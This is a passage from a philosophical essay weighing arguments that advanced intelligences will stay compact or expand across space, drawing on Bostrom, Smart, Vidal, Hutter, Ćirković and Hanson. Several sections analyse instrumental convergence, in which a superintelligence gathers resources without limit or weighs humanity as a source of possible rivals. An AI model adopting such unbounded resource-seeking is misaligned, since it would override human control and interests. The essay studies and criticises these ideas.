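A more radical objection to the orthogonality thesis is that it assumes an agent that already has a goal. A well-known definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object that an agent with a goal already has a problem to solve. They think intelligence begins earlier, with the formation of the problem and even of the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. A "universal goal" that included every other goal would not help, because any action that served some of those goals would defeat others.

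They define open-ended intelligence as a process in which many different parts, uncoordinated at first, come to work together and form a new individual. They call this individuation, and they regard values as one of its products. In a large market, for example, vendors may begin by asking very different prices for the same good. As buyers and sellers exchange information, the prices converge on a value that nobody was aiming for. Once a value becomes stable, it helps to define the individual that maintains it, as a steady body temperature helps to define a mammal.

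Identities can also be fluid. An orchestra that replaces one player in twenty each year changes little from one year to the next, but after a few decades it may have none of its original players and a different repertoire. Weinbaum and Veitas think most real individuals change gradually in this way. Such an agent could end up with goals that its earlier self neither had nor foresaw.

Their proposed measure of this intelligence combines integration, which is how strongly the states of the parts depend on one another, with operational complexity, which is how many distinct states the whole can be in. Intelligence requires a balance of the two, because parts that don't affect one another have no integration, and parts that all move in lockstep have little operational complexity. This is very close to the rough meaning of "richer organization" given earlier. It is therefore partly true by definition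 that growing intelligence means growing complexity, and we can't infer from this what a skilled planner would want. Weinbaum and Veitas also acknowledge that the process may be impossible to quantify in general, that it can run backwards, and that its final products seem inherently unpredictable.

The two theories are compatible, because Bostrom describes which goals a planner could have, and Weinbaum and Veitas describe how goals arise. Weinbaum and Veitas's theory gives little support to the idea that intelligence has any natural goal, because a process not directed by a prior goal can't have complexity as its objective, even if it produces a great deal of complexity.

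Goertzel, in *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond*, gives open-ended intelligence two overarching aims, which he calls individuation and self-transcendence. Individuation means surviving as a robust individual with limited resources, and self-transcendence means turning into something quite different from one's present self. Other goals tend to serve these two. The system may calculate which action has the highest expected reward, but only as a tool, and it can revise what counts as a reward. Goertzel contrasts this kind of system with the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical machine of enormous ability whose only goal is to turn the universe into paperclips. He argues that no open-ended intelligence would pursue that goal, because success would destroy its own individuality. He would class the paperclip maximizer as a rogue physical process, like an atom bomb, rather than a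 general intelligence.

Goertzel concedes that a paperclip maximizer may still be possible, and relabeling it wouldn't change what it did. Bostrom could restate his thesis in terms of "powerful planning systems" without weakening it. More usefully, Goertzel points out that designers don't have to build fixed reward maximizers. But then whether a machine has his two aims depends on its design and history, as with any other goals. He also thinks it is generally infeasible to predict which goals a system will pursue after it transcends itself. If he is right, that is a reason to be wary of forecasting either complexity or expansion.

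### A definition of open-endedness

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a more exact definition of a related idea. They call a system open-ended for a given observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable. The observer sees the first $t$ outputs and uses them to predict a later one, number $T$. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the expected error of that prediction. The outputs are novel if there is always a harder one to come:

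$$\text{for all } t \text{ and all } T > t, \text{ there is a } T' > T \text{ with } \ell(t,T') > \ell(t,T)$$

They are learnable if seeing more of the history always helps:

$$\text{for all } t < t' < T, \quad \ell(t',T) < \ell(t,T)$$

Three sources of numbers show how the definition works. A clock counts 1, 2, 3 and so on. A coin-tosser writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A counter starts at zero, adds one for heads and subtracts one for tails, and outputs its total after each toss. The observer knows all three rules, and the error is the squared difference between the observer's guess and the number.

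| Source | Error for output 10, nothing seen | Error for output 100, nothing seen | Error for output 100, first 90 seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin tosses | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Counter | 10 | 100 | 10 |

The observer can always predict the clock, and earlier coin tosses don't help to predict later ones, so neither source passes both tests. The best guess for the counter is its last known position, and the expected error is the number of steps since then, $T - t$. This error grows as the observer looks further ahead and shrinks as the observer sees more, so the counter passes both tests.

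Few people would say that a counter driven by coin tosses makes great discoveries. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide what is interesting by choosing a measure of error before knowing anything about the system. They illustrate this dependence on the observer with a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, an engineering student can, and an alien with far more knowledge might find nothing new in them. They say it is an open question whether all reasonable observers would eventually agree. They also suggest a looser version of learnability, in which more history only has to be unlikely to make predictions worse.

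Hughes and colleagues argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, but their definition describes a capacity, which a system can have without valuing discovery. One of their examples is AlphaGo, which improved at the board game Go by playing against itself. Its successive strategies were new to human experts and learnable by them, although its only objective was to win. They also count biological evolution as open-ended, and evolution has no objective. The capacity can also go unused. They note that a system built to pass the Turing test, which means convincing a judge that it is human, need not produce anything new after it passes.

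An open-ended goal, one that no finite achievement completes, need not involve endless discovery. A machine could calculate the decimals of pi forever with a single short program and never surprise anyone who knew the program. A wish for endless discovery would be a final goal, and under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could have it or lack it.

### The complexity-preservation argument

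An agent with no final interest in complexity might still protect it as a means. The online essay *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* argues that nearly every superintelligence would do so, though it presents the idea as speculative and invites criticism. Its reasoning has six premises:

1. Greater intelligence helps an agent to achieve almost any goal.
2. Intelligence is the quality of an agent's compressed model of the world, and the agent improves the model by finding patterns in complexity that it hasn't met before.
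3. Simulated complexity teaches nothing new, because a simulation only unpacks what the agent already knows.
4. Complexity that nobody has simulated is scarce, and the richest known deposit is life on Earth and human civilization.
5. The deposit is most informative if the agent leaves it alone.
6. Once the agent's survival is secure, the value of the deposit outweighs any reason to destroy it.

The essay concludes that a superintelligence would spread through the universe but leave the Earth and its vicinity intact, so that it could quietly study them.

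Premise 1 generally holds, with exceptions. Bostrom points out that information has no instrumental value if it will never affect a decision, and much of human culture might be useless to a superintelligence that makes paperclips. The essay's answer is that this superintelligence might one day meet a rival, and any human pattern might help in the contest. A small chance of a large benefit can justify a small sacrifice, but not every sacrifice.

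**Premise 2** rests on a connection between compression and prediction, since an observer who can predict a message well can also encode it briefly. Hughes and colleagues give a second definition of open-endedness in terms of compression and conjecture that, under suitable conditions, it is equivalent to the first. But the premise needs to be restricted to structure that the agent can learn and use, because not all complexity provides it. A string of coin tosses, for example, has very high Kolmogorov complexity but contains no pattern to learn.

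**Premise 3** would be right for an agent with unlimited time to compute, which would already know everything that follows from its rules and so would learn nothing from a simulation. Real agents have limits, and can know the rules of chess without knowing the best move in every position. The essay's example of sterile simulation is a chess program playing against itself, yet Hughes and colleagues list chess among the games in which self-play has matched or exceeded human players. AlphaGo found winning moves that human professionals would have been unlikely to play, and people can improve by studying its games. The essay describes simulation as "merely discovering the implications" of existing knowledge, but for a limited mind those implications can be most of what there is to learn, as they are in mathematics.

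A weaker version of the premise still holds. A simulation can't show whether its own rules match the world, and it can't supply facts that the rules leave open, such as which beetles live in a particular forest. Simulated worlds can also run out of surprises. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants, whose behaviour stopped becoming more novel after about a month of training. They also think that self-play in games can't by itself yield science that combines insights from distant fields. Self-play can even miss simple strategies within its own game. Researchers found strategies that amateurs could learn and that beat programs modelled on AlphaGo's successor, although these strategies also came from a computer search.

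**Premise 4** is plausible for life and civilization, as far as anyone knows. But their value to the agent falls as it learns from them. Once the agent can predict human affairs well enough for its purposes, they are no longer novel in the relevant sense. A detailed record would preserve past patterns, so the agent would have a reason to keep people alive only for the new patterns they might produce.

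The main objection printed beneath the essay, to **Premise 5**, is that a flourishing and undisturbed human society is unlikely to be the best way to arrange molecules so that they generate instructive surprises. The agent might do better with enslaved humans, an engineered species or a carefully designed chaotic machine. A reply there compares interference to contaminating a data set, like training a language model on another model's output. That is a good reason to leave some of the evidence untouched, but not all of it, since scientists learn a great deal from experiments, which involve deliberate interference.

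Whether premise 6 holds depends on the circumstances. An interstellar civilization would give up very little by sparing one planet. But people who had built one superintelligence could build another, so humanity would remain a possible source of rivals, and the essay ranks survival above complexity.

The essay also cites human behaviour as evidence. As people have become more powerful, they have protected isolated islanders from contact, sterilized Mars probes and built an environmental movement. But many of the people involved care about islanders and wildlife for their own sake, so the examples don't show that intelligence leads to such concern regardless of an agent's final goals. Growing power has also helped people destroy many habitats and languages. At most, the argument shows that a superintelligence with more to learn has some reason to preserve a useful source of surprises, but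 not that it has any reason to make the people in it happy or free.

### From "tends to" to "ought to"

Even if intelligence tends to increase knowledge or complexity, concluding that it ought to requires a further premise, that whatever intelligent beings tend to do is worth doing. Few people would accept this premise if it were stated openly, since intelligent beings have also tended to wage war. It is easier to miss when a single word, such as "objective", can mean both a tendency and a goal worth pursuing.

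Dick's argument depends on the word "peril". A society that may perish unless it becomes more intelligent has a reason to do so only if its members want it to survive, and their reason also depends on what would survive. Dick quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who foresaw "the tide of cultural change" sweeping the human race away in favour of its artificial offspring. People who don't regard those machines as their successors could follow Dick's principle and lose what they wanted to save. For Goertzel, the key word is "intelligence". If a paperclip maximizer doesn't count as a general intelligence, calling a goal natural to intelligence sounds like approval only because of how intelligence was defined.

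Defenders can best answer by starting from an agent that is unsure what is worth wanting, instead of arguing from a tendency. Bostrom observes that people often don't know exactly what their final values are, and want to revise their beliefs about them as they learn more about themselves. Weinbaum and Veitas add that forming goals itself takes a kind of intelligence. An agent that is unsure of its values has reason to learn more before it does anything irreversible, and to avoid destroying intricate things it doesn't yet understand. The "ought" in this argument comes from an explicit premise, that an agent should try to get its values right. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with that premise because it concerns what agents could want and leaves open what they should want.

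This answer gives no reason to seek understanding to a machine that wants only to compute the decimals of pi and has no doubts about that goal. An agent that does have doubts has a reason to seek understanding, as a means of choosing well, but it might conclude after further inquiry that neither more complexity nor more territory was worth having.

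## Arguments that advanced intelligence will stay compact

If intelligence doesn't come with a goal, a forecast that civilizations will stay small needs other support. The futurist John Smart bases his forecast on a pattern he sees in the history of the universe, while Ćirković bases his on the motives a civilization would have, and the disadvantages it would face, once it was no longer biological. Both hold a minority view. *The transcension hypothesis* acknowledges that most people in SETI expect advanced civilizations to spread.

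### The transcension hypothesis

Smart claims that all advanced civilizations move into ever smaller and denser domains and end in black-hole-like states, where outsiders can no longer observe them. His argument has four premises:

1. Over the history of the universe, the most complex systems have occupied smaller and smaller regions.
2. These systems have also needed less and less space, time, energy and matter to perform each function.
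3. Both trends are developmental. They unfold in much the same way wherever intelligence arises, as the growth of an embryo does, and don't depend on local accidents.
4. The process continues until a civilization reaches a black hole or something like one.

Smart supports the claim about shrinking regions with a long sequence of examples. Matter first filled the universe. Then came superclusters of galaxies, the first galaxies, stars rich in heavy elements, and the habitable zones around such stars. Bacteria and similar organisms live on a single planet, from miles down in its crust to miles up in its air. Organisms with more complex cells live closer to the surface, human civilizations occupy parts of the surface, and industrial cities occupy smaller parts still. Smart expects self-aware machines to come next and take up, at least initially, only a small part of a city.

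The early steps in Smart's sequence are out of order, since on the standard account galaxies formed before the superclusters that now contain them. More seriously, nearly every item is part of the one before it. Planets orbit stars and cities stand on planets, so the regions have to shrink, whatever complex systems tend to do in general. Someone could write an equally long sequence that grows: a bacterium a thousandth of a millimetre long, a complex cell ten times that length, an animal made of trillions of cells, a tribe, a nation, and a world economy in which one phone contains parts from several continents. Smart's sequence also shrinks partly because he changes what he measures, from the range of the whole group for bacteria to the space that the first few would fill for machines.

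Smart's definition of complexity makes this harder to fix, because a whole contains every combination of structure and function that its parts contain. The Earth therefore scores at least as high as any city on it, and the most complex system is always the largest one considered. Smart could reply that he means the most combinations per unit of volume. That is reasonable to study, but complexity can become denser without taking up less space overall, just as a country can build more cities while its existing ones grow denser.

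Smart acknowledges that complex systems spread. Supernovas throw matter a long way, life moved from the sea onto the land, and people settled much of the Earth. He also expects intelligent robots to colonize the solar system soon. But he considers such expansions brief and limited. He thinks a system at a given level of complexity spreads until it reaches its limits or produces the next level, and that its spread never keeps accelerating.

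But life never withdrew from the land, and its expansion there was brief only in the sense that the land eventually filled up. Coastlines, climates and the size of the planet stopped earlier expansions, but they would not confine a civilization with spacecraft. Even a brief expansion could be enormous. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a civilization that spread at 1% of the speed of light would cross it in about ten million years, less than a thousandth of the age of the universe. Smart's rule is therefore compatible with a fully settled galaxy.

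The premise about shrinking resources has better support. Smart calls the trend STEM compression, after space, time, energy and matter, and computing is the clearest case. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, reports that computing resources had doubled every 1.5 years for fifty years, which multiplies them by about ten billion. Other technologies have improved far less. Ćirković cites the communication theorist Paul Levinson, who observes that communication and transport long advanced side by side (printing with sailing, radio with the car, television with the passenger plane) until digital technology advanced much faster than transport. The energy needed to lift a tonne into orbit can't fall by a factor of ten billion, because gravity sets a minimum. So the trend is strongest for information processing. That might be most of what a digital mind does, but using fewer resources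 per operation needn't lower total consumption. A civilization that halves the energy of each operation and performs three times as many operations uses 50% more energy.

### From a trend to a law

Smart takes the idea of a developmental law from evolutionary developmental biology, or "evo-devo". His earlier chapter, *Evo Devo Universe?*, distinguishes evolutionary processes, which are random, creative and divergent, from developmental ones, which are predictable, robust and convergent. Identical twins, for example, differ in the fine wiring of their brains, but both go through infancy, puberty and old age. Smart estimates that only about 2 to 5% of the genes in complex organisms direct development, and he thinks the universe may work in a similar way. If so, two universes with identical physical constants would contain different species, technologies and bodies of knowledge but pass the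 same milestones. He proposes that the retreat to small scales is one of these milestones.

Smart also says that people can predict a developmental process if they either know enough physics to model it or have experience of earlier cycles. Embryologists have watched many embryos develop, but nobody has watched another universe, another civilization, or this civilization past its present stage, and nobody has a theory from which the retreat follows. The law is therefore a guess by Smart's own criterion. He comes close to admitting this when he writes that proving the hypothesis with today's science may be impossible. Trends can also last a long time and then stop. The maximum size of land animals increased over more than a hundred million years, up to the biggest dinosaurs, and no land animal has matched them since.

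The analogy also lacks a mechanism. Embryos develop reliably because natural selection favoured reliable development in their ancestors. A universe could acquire a developmental programme in this way only if it inherited something from ancestors. Smart suggests that universes reproduce, possibly through black holes, so his law depends on a second hypothesis with even less evidence.

Smart regards civilizations that stay in ordinary space as developmental failures, and expects them to be very rare because few organisms fail late in development. When he restated his views in a 2021 essay on the website Centauri Dreams, a reader objected that adults may look stable because defective embryos have already died. Smart replied that mature organisms also have better machinery for keeping themselves stable. He wasn't sure which factor mattered more, though he leaned towards the machinery. The reader's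 objection is stronger for civilizations, because nothing in Smart's account removes the failures as death removes defective embryos. A civilization that never transcended would still exist, perhaps with more worlds than before. Smart also hasn't justified calling such civilizations failures, since a settled galaxy would be a failure only if it departed from a developmental plan, and nobody has shown that such a plan exists.

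### Black holes as the end point

*The transcension hypothesis* lists many uses for black holes, including computing, energy and forward time travel. Time passes more slowly near a black hole than far from it, so a civilization there could reach the distant future after what felt like a short wait. Smart hopes civilizations that had done this could merge and pool what each had learned. He also suggests that mature civilizations would avoid sending messages or probes beforehand, because these would make the recipients more like the senders and leave less variety to pool.

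The inference from present trends to a black hole is weak, however well a black hole would compute. A given amount of matter now performs more functions, but it has hardly become denser. A brain is about as dense as water and silicon is a little more than twice as dense, while the centre of the Sun is about 150 times as dense as water. Turning the Earth into a black hole would mean squeezing it into a ball less than two centimetres across, about $10^{27}$ times as dense as silicon. Miniaturization could stop anywhere before that point, for example at machines whose smallest parts are single atoms. A civilization that stopped there could stay compact for ever without transcending.

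### Vidal's two-scale version

Vidal also concludes that advanced civilizations will use black holes, but he does not rely on a developmental law. He treats the move down the Barrow scale as a visible trend in technology and assumes that an intelligent civilization will follow it to the bottom of the scale, whatever use it then finds for black holes. His book *The Beginning and the End* (2013) uses Smart's motto "Our destiny is density" to introduce the Kardashev and Barrow scales.

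This is a large assumption, because much of the scale is still beyond the reach of experiments. Vidal supports it with several reasons why black holes would attract an intelligent civilization. The physicist Roger Penrose worked out how to extract energy from a spinning black hole by dropping matter into it in a carefully chosen way. Black holes could also dispose of waste, propel starships, test theories of physics and perhaps perform computations that ordinary computers can't. Because their gravity bends light, they could serve as lenses for very powerful telescopes. Vidal's most philosophical reason is that intelligence solves problems, and the longest-term problem is how life can survive as the universe runs out of usable energy. He thinks black holes might be part of the solution.

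Some of these uses would draw a civilization outwards. A starship is useful only to a civilization that wants to travel. The Sun can also act as a gravitational lens, but its focus for light begins at 550 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, or about 18 times Neptune's. If black holes are a good source of energy, a civilization that spreads can reach more of them.

Vidal also differs from Smart on energy. Smart's civilizations become so efficient that they disappear from view. Vidal's KII-BΩ civilizations would be compact but use enormous power, since each would feed on a whole star. When Vidal proposed that smaller technology is more efficient, there was little theory to support it. Gurses knew of no earlier work that had assigned a minimum energy per operation to each Barrow level.

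Combining the scales doesn't by itself predict that a civilization will stay compact, because it could learn to manipulate the smallest structures and also use the energy of a galaxy. Predicting compactness also requires a reason why the civilization would stop at one star.

### Inward and outward explosions

Hutter considers a society of software minds whose computing power grows explosively, and distinguishes two ways in which this could happen. In symbols, the society's total computation per second is

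$$C = M \times \eta$$

where $M$ is the mass of its computers and $\eta$ is the number of operations per second that each kilogram performs. In an outward explosion $M$ grows and $\eta$ stays the same, because the society turns more and more matter into computers of fixed efficiency. In an inward explosion $M$ stays the same and $\eta$ grows, until the matter has become "computronium", the best computer per unit of matter that is theoretically possible. Doubling either quantity doubles $C$.

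Hutter considers how each kind of explosion would affect biological humans who take no part. In an inward explosion, the inhabitants of the computers would speed up until nobody outside could follow them, and their activity might look like random noise, as perfectly compressed information does. An outward explosion would compete with the humans for matter. The humans might flee for a while, but in theory only the speed of light limits how fast the computers could spread, so escape would eventually become impossible.

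Hutter observes that people explored outwards for most of their history and have only recently begun to explore inwards, into virtual worlds. He says this is because designers can make virtual worlds as interesting as they like, while the remaining outward frontiers, the deep sea and space, are expensive to explore. He writes that expansion usually follows "the way of least resistance", and in 2012 he saw it going both outwards, towards more computers, and inwards, towards faster ones.

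On this reasoning, whether a society stays compact depends on prices. A society that wants more computation can buy 1% more matter or 1% more efficiency, whichever is cheaper. While chips are still improving quickly and spaceflight is expensive, it will grow mostly inwards. But Hutter says that inward growth ends at computronium, whereas outward growth can continue until the society has used up all the matter it can reach. As a society approaches computronium, it becomes unable to buy more efficiency at any price and can keep growing only by adding matter.

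A society that follows the path of least resistance will therefore be compact for a time, but it will stay compact only if at some point it stops wanting more computation. Such a society needn't stagnate. Hutter expects a virtual society with fixed resources to keep producing inventions, fashions and art.

### The motive for expansion

Ćirković's *Against the Empire* argues that many futurists are inconsistent. They explain human expansion by natural selection and expect machines or uploaded minds (human minds copied into computers) to replace biological people, yet they predict that these successors will keep expanding. Without genes to pass on, the successors would have no biological reason to colonize. He thinks religious fervour and feelings of superiority, which inspired some past empires, are unlikely to replace that motive. Building things molecule by molecule would use resources so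 efficiently that there would be no economic need for an empire. A community that wanted to shape its surroundings would also prefer digital worlds to planets, because it could change digital worlds without limit.

Vidal argues that a civilization would not have to leave when its star dies. Fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, and the gravitational field of the remnant holds at least ten times more. He cites an estimate that a civilization near Type I could live off the matter of a Sun-like star for up to two million times the present age of the universe.

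Hutter shows how the motive to expand could return without biology. Where software minds compete for limited computing resources, those that want resources will tend to get more of them and multiply, eventually making up most of the society. This pressure persists in digital worlds because they run on hardware, and a bigger or more detailed world needs more of it.

One of Ćirković's own illustrations also weakens his argument. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, uploaded minds need so few resources to copy themselves that they can send the copies between galaxies. If leaving takes almost no resources, mild curiosity is enough of a motive. Ćirković is right that nobody should assume machines will inherit a biological urge to spread. But some machines may want to spread for other reasons, and they would stay home only if leaving took a lot of resources.

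### The costs of colonization

Ćirković thinks interstellar colonization will probably always take substantial resources, unless physics allows shortcuts such as wormholes. He considers Spain and Portugal clear examples of empires that cost more than they brought in, and reports that some historians say the same of all other empires. If other civilizations already occupy the best sites, the colonizer also has to spend resources on wars and an arms race, which leaves less for its other aims.

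Ćirković adds a scenario from the economist Robin Hanson, "burning the cosmic commons". As Ćirković describes it, expanding civilizations form a front of industrial activity around a largely exhausted volume of space. Since people can already see this danger, he expects advanced civilizations to choose a different path early in their histories. If a civilization did try to build an empire, its more efficient neighbours might even contain it.

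The historical evidence is weaker than it looks. One of the three works he cites for the claim about other empires is an article on the Portuguese in Angola called "The Myth of Uneconomic Imperialism", a title that suggests the opposite conclusion. More importantly, much of the cost of past empires came from conquering and governing people who already lived there, and an empty planetary system has no inhabitants. The calculation also covers only the colonizing country. Even if Portugal lost money on its empire, Brazil now has about twenty times as many people as Portugal. A civilization that could build self-copying probes would have to pay for only the first few.

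People often fail to prevent a disaster they foresee when each of them gains by contributing to it, as overfishing shows. So although Hanson's scenario is a good reason to want an agreement against unlimited expansion, it gives little reason to expect one. The resources needed for expansion remain a serious obstacle for any civilization that gains little from distant colonies. The size of that obstacle depends on the engineering, about which the accounts of European empires contain almost no information.

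### Other biospheres and the danger of tyranny

Two of Ćirković's arguments concern what a civilization ought to do. The first is that colonization could harm alien life. NASA changed the final course of its Galileo spacecraft to avoid any risk of carrying organisms from Earth to Jupiter's moon Europa. Settlers would pose a far greater risk, because colonization quite plausibly requires replacing local ecosystems with imported ones. Ćirković allows that survival might justify this, but a civilization that can live well at home doesn't have that excuse. Taking resources that belong to another intelligent species would be aggression.

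An expanding civilization could avoid most of this harm by using only lifeless matter. The Earth intercepts about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilization could leave a planet like it with all its daylight and still collect almost all of the star's light. Ćirković's argument would still rule out settling living worlds, but nearly all the matter and energy in the galaxy would remain available unless it is also wrong to use lifeless objects such as asteroids.

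Ćirković's other argument is that empires invite tyranny. A state that keeps large forces for conquest can turn them against its own citizens. The ancient Greeks compared the Athenian empire to a tyranny, and Ćirković counts totalitarian rule among the few dangers that could still threaten a very advanced civilization. He claims only a "weak imbalance" in favour of compact states, since any community could fall under totalitarian rule.

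Even that may be too much, because distance protects people from their rulers. An order sent to a colony ten light years away arrives ten years later, and the colonists can ignore it. In a compact civilization everyone is within reach of the police, and dissidents have nowhere to go. To stay compact, a civilization would also have to prevent any group of its members from ever leaving, which might take a lot of surveillance. Hutter thinks that replacing competition with global collaboration in a virtual society might require a powerful single government and severe limits on privacy and freedom, and a compact civilization could face the same problem.

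Both arguments are more useful as advice than as forecasts. A civilization might know that settlement would destroy ecosystems and still not care. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, its intelligence alone wouldn't make it care.

### The record of city-states

The last argument comes from human history. Ćirković counts no more than two dozen imperial powers, from Assyria to the present-day United States. He contrasts these with countless city-states in Greece, Babylonia, medieval Italy, the Andes and elsewhere, which together have a much longer tradition. He also attributes the long lives of Chinese civilization and the Roman Catholic Church to an understanding of their limits, and thinks disregard for such limits helped bring down every empire.

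He calls this his weakest argument and says that historical arguments for expansion have the same weakness. The argument's most serious problem is that it conflicts with his argument about motive. If postbiological minds won't share the drives that shaped human history, then the habits of human states are hardly evidence of whether those minds will expand or stay compact.

The examples are also doubtful. Counting states gives a small town the same weight as Rome, though a few empires absorbed a large share of the world's people. Greek city-states founded colonies from Spain to the Black Sea, unified China was an empire, and the Catholic Church has members on every inhabited continent. Ćirković quotes David Hume's praise for "neighbouring and independent states" that are linked by trade and keep one another in check. Independent settlements around different stars would fit that description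 at least as well as a single civilization around one star.

### How far Smart and Ćirković differ

Ćirković writes that Smart reaches very similar conclusions from somewhat different premises, but their claims differ greatly in strength. *The transcension hypothesis* claims in its full title that sufficiently advanced civilizations "invariably" leave our universe, and in its abstract that transcension is "by far the norm" for mature ones. In his 2021 essay, Smart still wrote that the most complex networks always head inward, though he conceded that little science exists to prove or disprove his wider beliefs about postbiological life.

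Ćirković's stated thesis is only that advanced civilizations are "more likely" to optimize than to expand, and he expects real ones to do some of both. He is not entirely consistent, since he also concludes that very few evolutionary paths, or almost none, lead to galactic empires. His arguments support the first, weaker claim at best, because none of them rules out expansion by a civilization with unusual motives, few scruples or probes that take few resources to build.

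Smart also expects civilizations to leave ordinary space permanently, while Ćirković expects them to live on the resources of a planetary system, though over very long periods the whole civilization might move to a better location. A very old civilization still living quietly around its star would therefore count against Smart's hypothesis and in favour of Ćirković's. If astronomers found a civilization that had filled its galaxy, Ćirković could treat it as one of the unlikely cases, but Smart would have to explain how a developmental failure had lasted so long and grown so large.

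## Arguments that advanced intelligence will expand

Most people who predict expansion argue that nearly every goal takes matter and energy, that lineages which spread come to outnumber those which don't, and that copies in many places survive local disasters. They add that a civilization able to cross interstellar space could settle a vast region with a tiny part of its resources. Ćirković expects the motive for expansion to lapse once a civilization no longer has genes to pass on, but these arguments don't depend on a motive to pass on genes.

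### Resources as a means to almost any goal

Bostrom pairs the orthogonality thesis with a second one, which he calls instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims would help an agent to reach almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to adopt them whatever they ultimately want. His argument that gathering resources is one of these aims has three premises:

1. With mature technology, an agent can turn matter and free energy into almost anything.
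2. For most final goals, more of these products means more success, or a better chance of it.
3. Gathering the resources takes less than they bring in.

An agent could use extra matter to run its own mind faster or for longer, to create new lives, or to build backups and defences. A machine that calculates the decimals of pi would calculate more of them, and a civilization devoted to complexity would create more of it, on any measure of complexity that adds across different systems.

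The third premise relies on self-copying spacecraft (von Neumann probes), because a civilization would have to build only the first successful one. Bostrom therefore thinks expansion could be worthwhile even for small gains. He gives the example of a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet, which could still use distant matter to build computers that work out how best to run the planet, and to build stronger defences around it.

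But distant computers help the planet only if their results come back. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) observes that sending probes leaves open what they would do on arrival and how they could send matter or energy home. An answer from a galaxy a hundred million light years away takes at least a hundred million years to arrive. An answer from the farthest galaxies a probe can reach would never arrive, because cosmic expansion would carry those galaxies away too fast. An agent with purely local goals therefore has much more reason to use nearby stars than distant galaxies. An agent that values paperclips or happy lives wherever they exist doesn't have this problem.

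Impatience might also limit expansion, since an agent may value future gains less the later they come. Bostrom argues that such an agent still wouldn't stop expanding, because the present cost of a launch far in the future shrinks by the same factor as the present value of what it brings in. But he treats the effect of flight time as a constant factor, and that factor can be enormous. At a discount of 1% a year, a gain that arrives 100 years after launch keeps 37% of its value, while one that arrives after a million years is worth practically nothing. An impatient agent might therefore keep expanding from star to star forever without having any reason to aim at another galaxy.

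### Goals that a finite stock would satisfy

Bostrom argues that even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might gather resources without limit if it maximizes its probability of success. Once it has made the paperclips, it can't be perfectly certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specifications, so it can check again and then build better equipment for checking. Suppose the first count leaves a one-in-a-million chance of error and each recount removes 99% of the remaining risk. The third recount raises the probability of success by only about one in ten billion, but the agent will still do it if no other action would raise that probability more.

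Bostrom adds the condition that using the extra resources has no downside that matters to the agent, and this condition easily fails. An agent with a slight preference for using less would stop after a few recounts, and so would one content with 99.9999% certainty. Expansion could also endanger the paperclips. If probes copy themselves many times, a faulty descendant might return and melt the paperclips. If the chance of that exceeds one in ten billion, the agent does better to skip the third recount than to launch probes to support it. The example shows that an agent with a finite goal may still expand, but not that such agents usually do.

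Other goals give an agent direct reasons not to expand. Bostrom lists reasons why a superintelligence without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped: it has no use for the technology, developing it would take too many resources, one of its final values forbids it, it fears what would happen if its rule broke up, or it has made a binding promise. The same reasons could keep it from expanding. Yet even an agent that wanted every other star left untouched might send out guards to keep others away.

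Bostrom limits the conclusion to agents without powerful rivals. A latecomer might find that others had already taken everything, and he admits that nobody fully understands how a superintelligence should act if it suspects it is not alone.

### Selection among lineages

Even if the great majority of civilizations stop expanding when they have enough, they might end up with a small share of the universe. *The Great Filter* argues that other colonists will outnumber those who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate. If a thousand civilizations each start with one planetary system, and only one of them expands, doubling its number of systems every 10,000 years, it will have 1,024 systems after 100,000 years and the others will have 999 between them. After another 100,000 years it will have more than a million. The doubling can't last, because a frontier moving at constant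 speed encloses a volume that grows only with the cube of time, but by then the other civilizations will hold a tiny share of the systems.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, turned this idea into an economic model. Stars are oases in nearly empty space. A seed lands at one, grows into a colony and eventually launches more seeds. If the colony has accumulated resources $R$, a launching facility takes $F$ and each seed takes $C$, it can launch $(R-F)/C$ seeds. Only one seed in $A$ survives the journey, so the average number of successful daughter colonies at an empty frontier is

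$$G = \frac{R - F}{C A}$$

Let $x$ be the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, $T$ the time between them, and $G$ the average number of daughter colonies each colony founds. The lineages at the front are those with the largest $x/T$ for which $G$ is at least 1. If frontier colonies averaged more than one daughter each, some could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther, still replace themselves, and pull ahead. This continues until, on average, exactly one seed from each colony succeeds.

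The model also predicts that seeds will be tough. Suppose the risk per light year is constant and one plain seed in a trillion survives a journey. Seeds that can penetrate twice as far would survive it one time in a million, and seeds that can penetrate four times as far would survive it one time in a thousand. Frontier colonists would therefore devote a great deal of resources to armour.

The result depends on four conditions:

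1. Colonists differ in their values, or their values can change.
2. Colonies are free to act on their own values.
3. Nobody enforces ownership of empty oases, so whoever lands first keeps them.
4. The process lasts long enough for the fastest lineages to reach the front.

Hanson calls these assumptions reasonable but not the only reasonable ones. Where they hold, selection favors the colonists who reach stars first, regardless of what they build there, so the winners might leave behind nothing that anyone would call rich organization.

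Physicist S. Jay Olson argues that an expansionist majority isn't necessary. Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion of life*, considers civilizations that have already filled a galaxy and built self-replicating spacecraft. If "even the mildest preference for expansion" arises in any one of their hundred billion planetary systems, they will go on to other galaxies. If each of $n$ systems independently has a chance $p$ of starting, the chance that at least one does is

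$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With a hundred billion systems and a chance of only one in ten billion for each, this comes to 99.995%.

The number is impressive because the civilization has already expanded, which makes $n$ large. Olson's argument therefore doesn't show whether a civilization around one star will start expanding. The calculation also assumes that the systems decide independently, which a strong central authority might prevent.

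### Coordination, policing and stable goals

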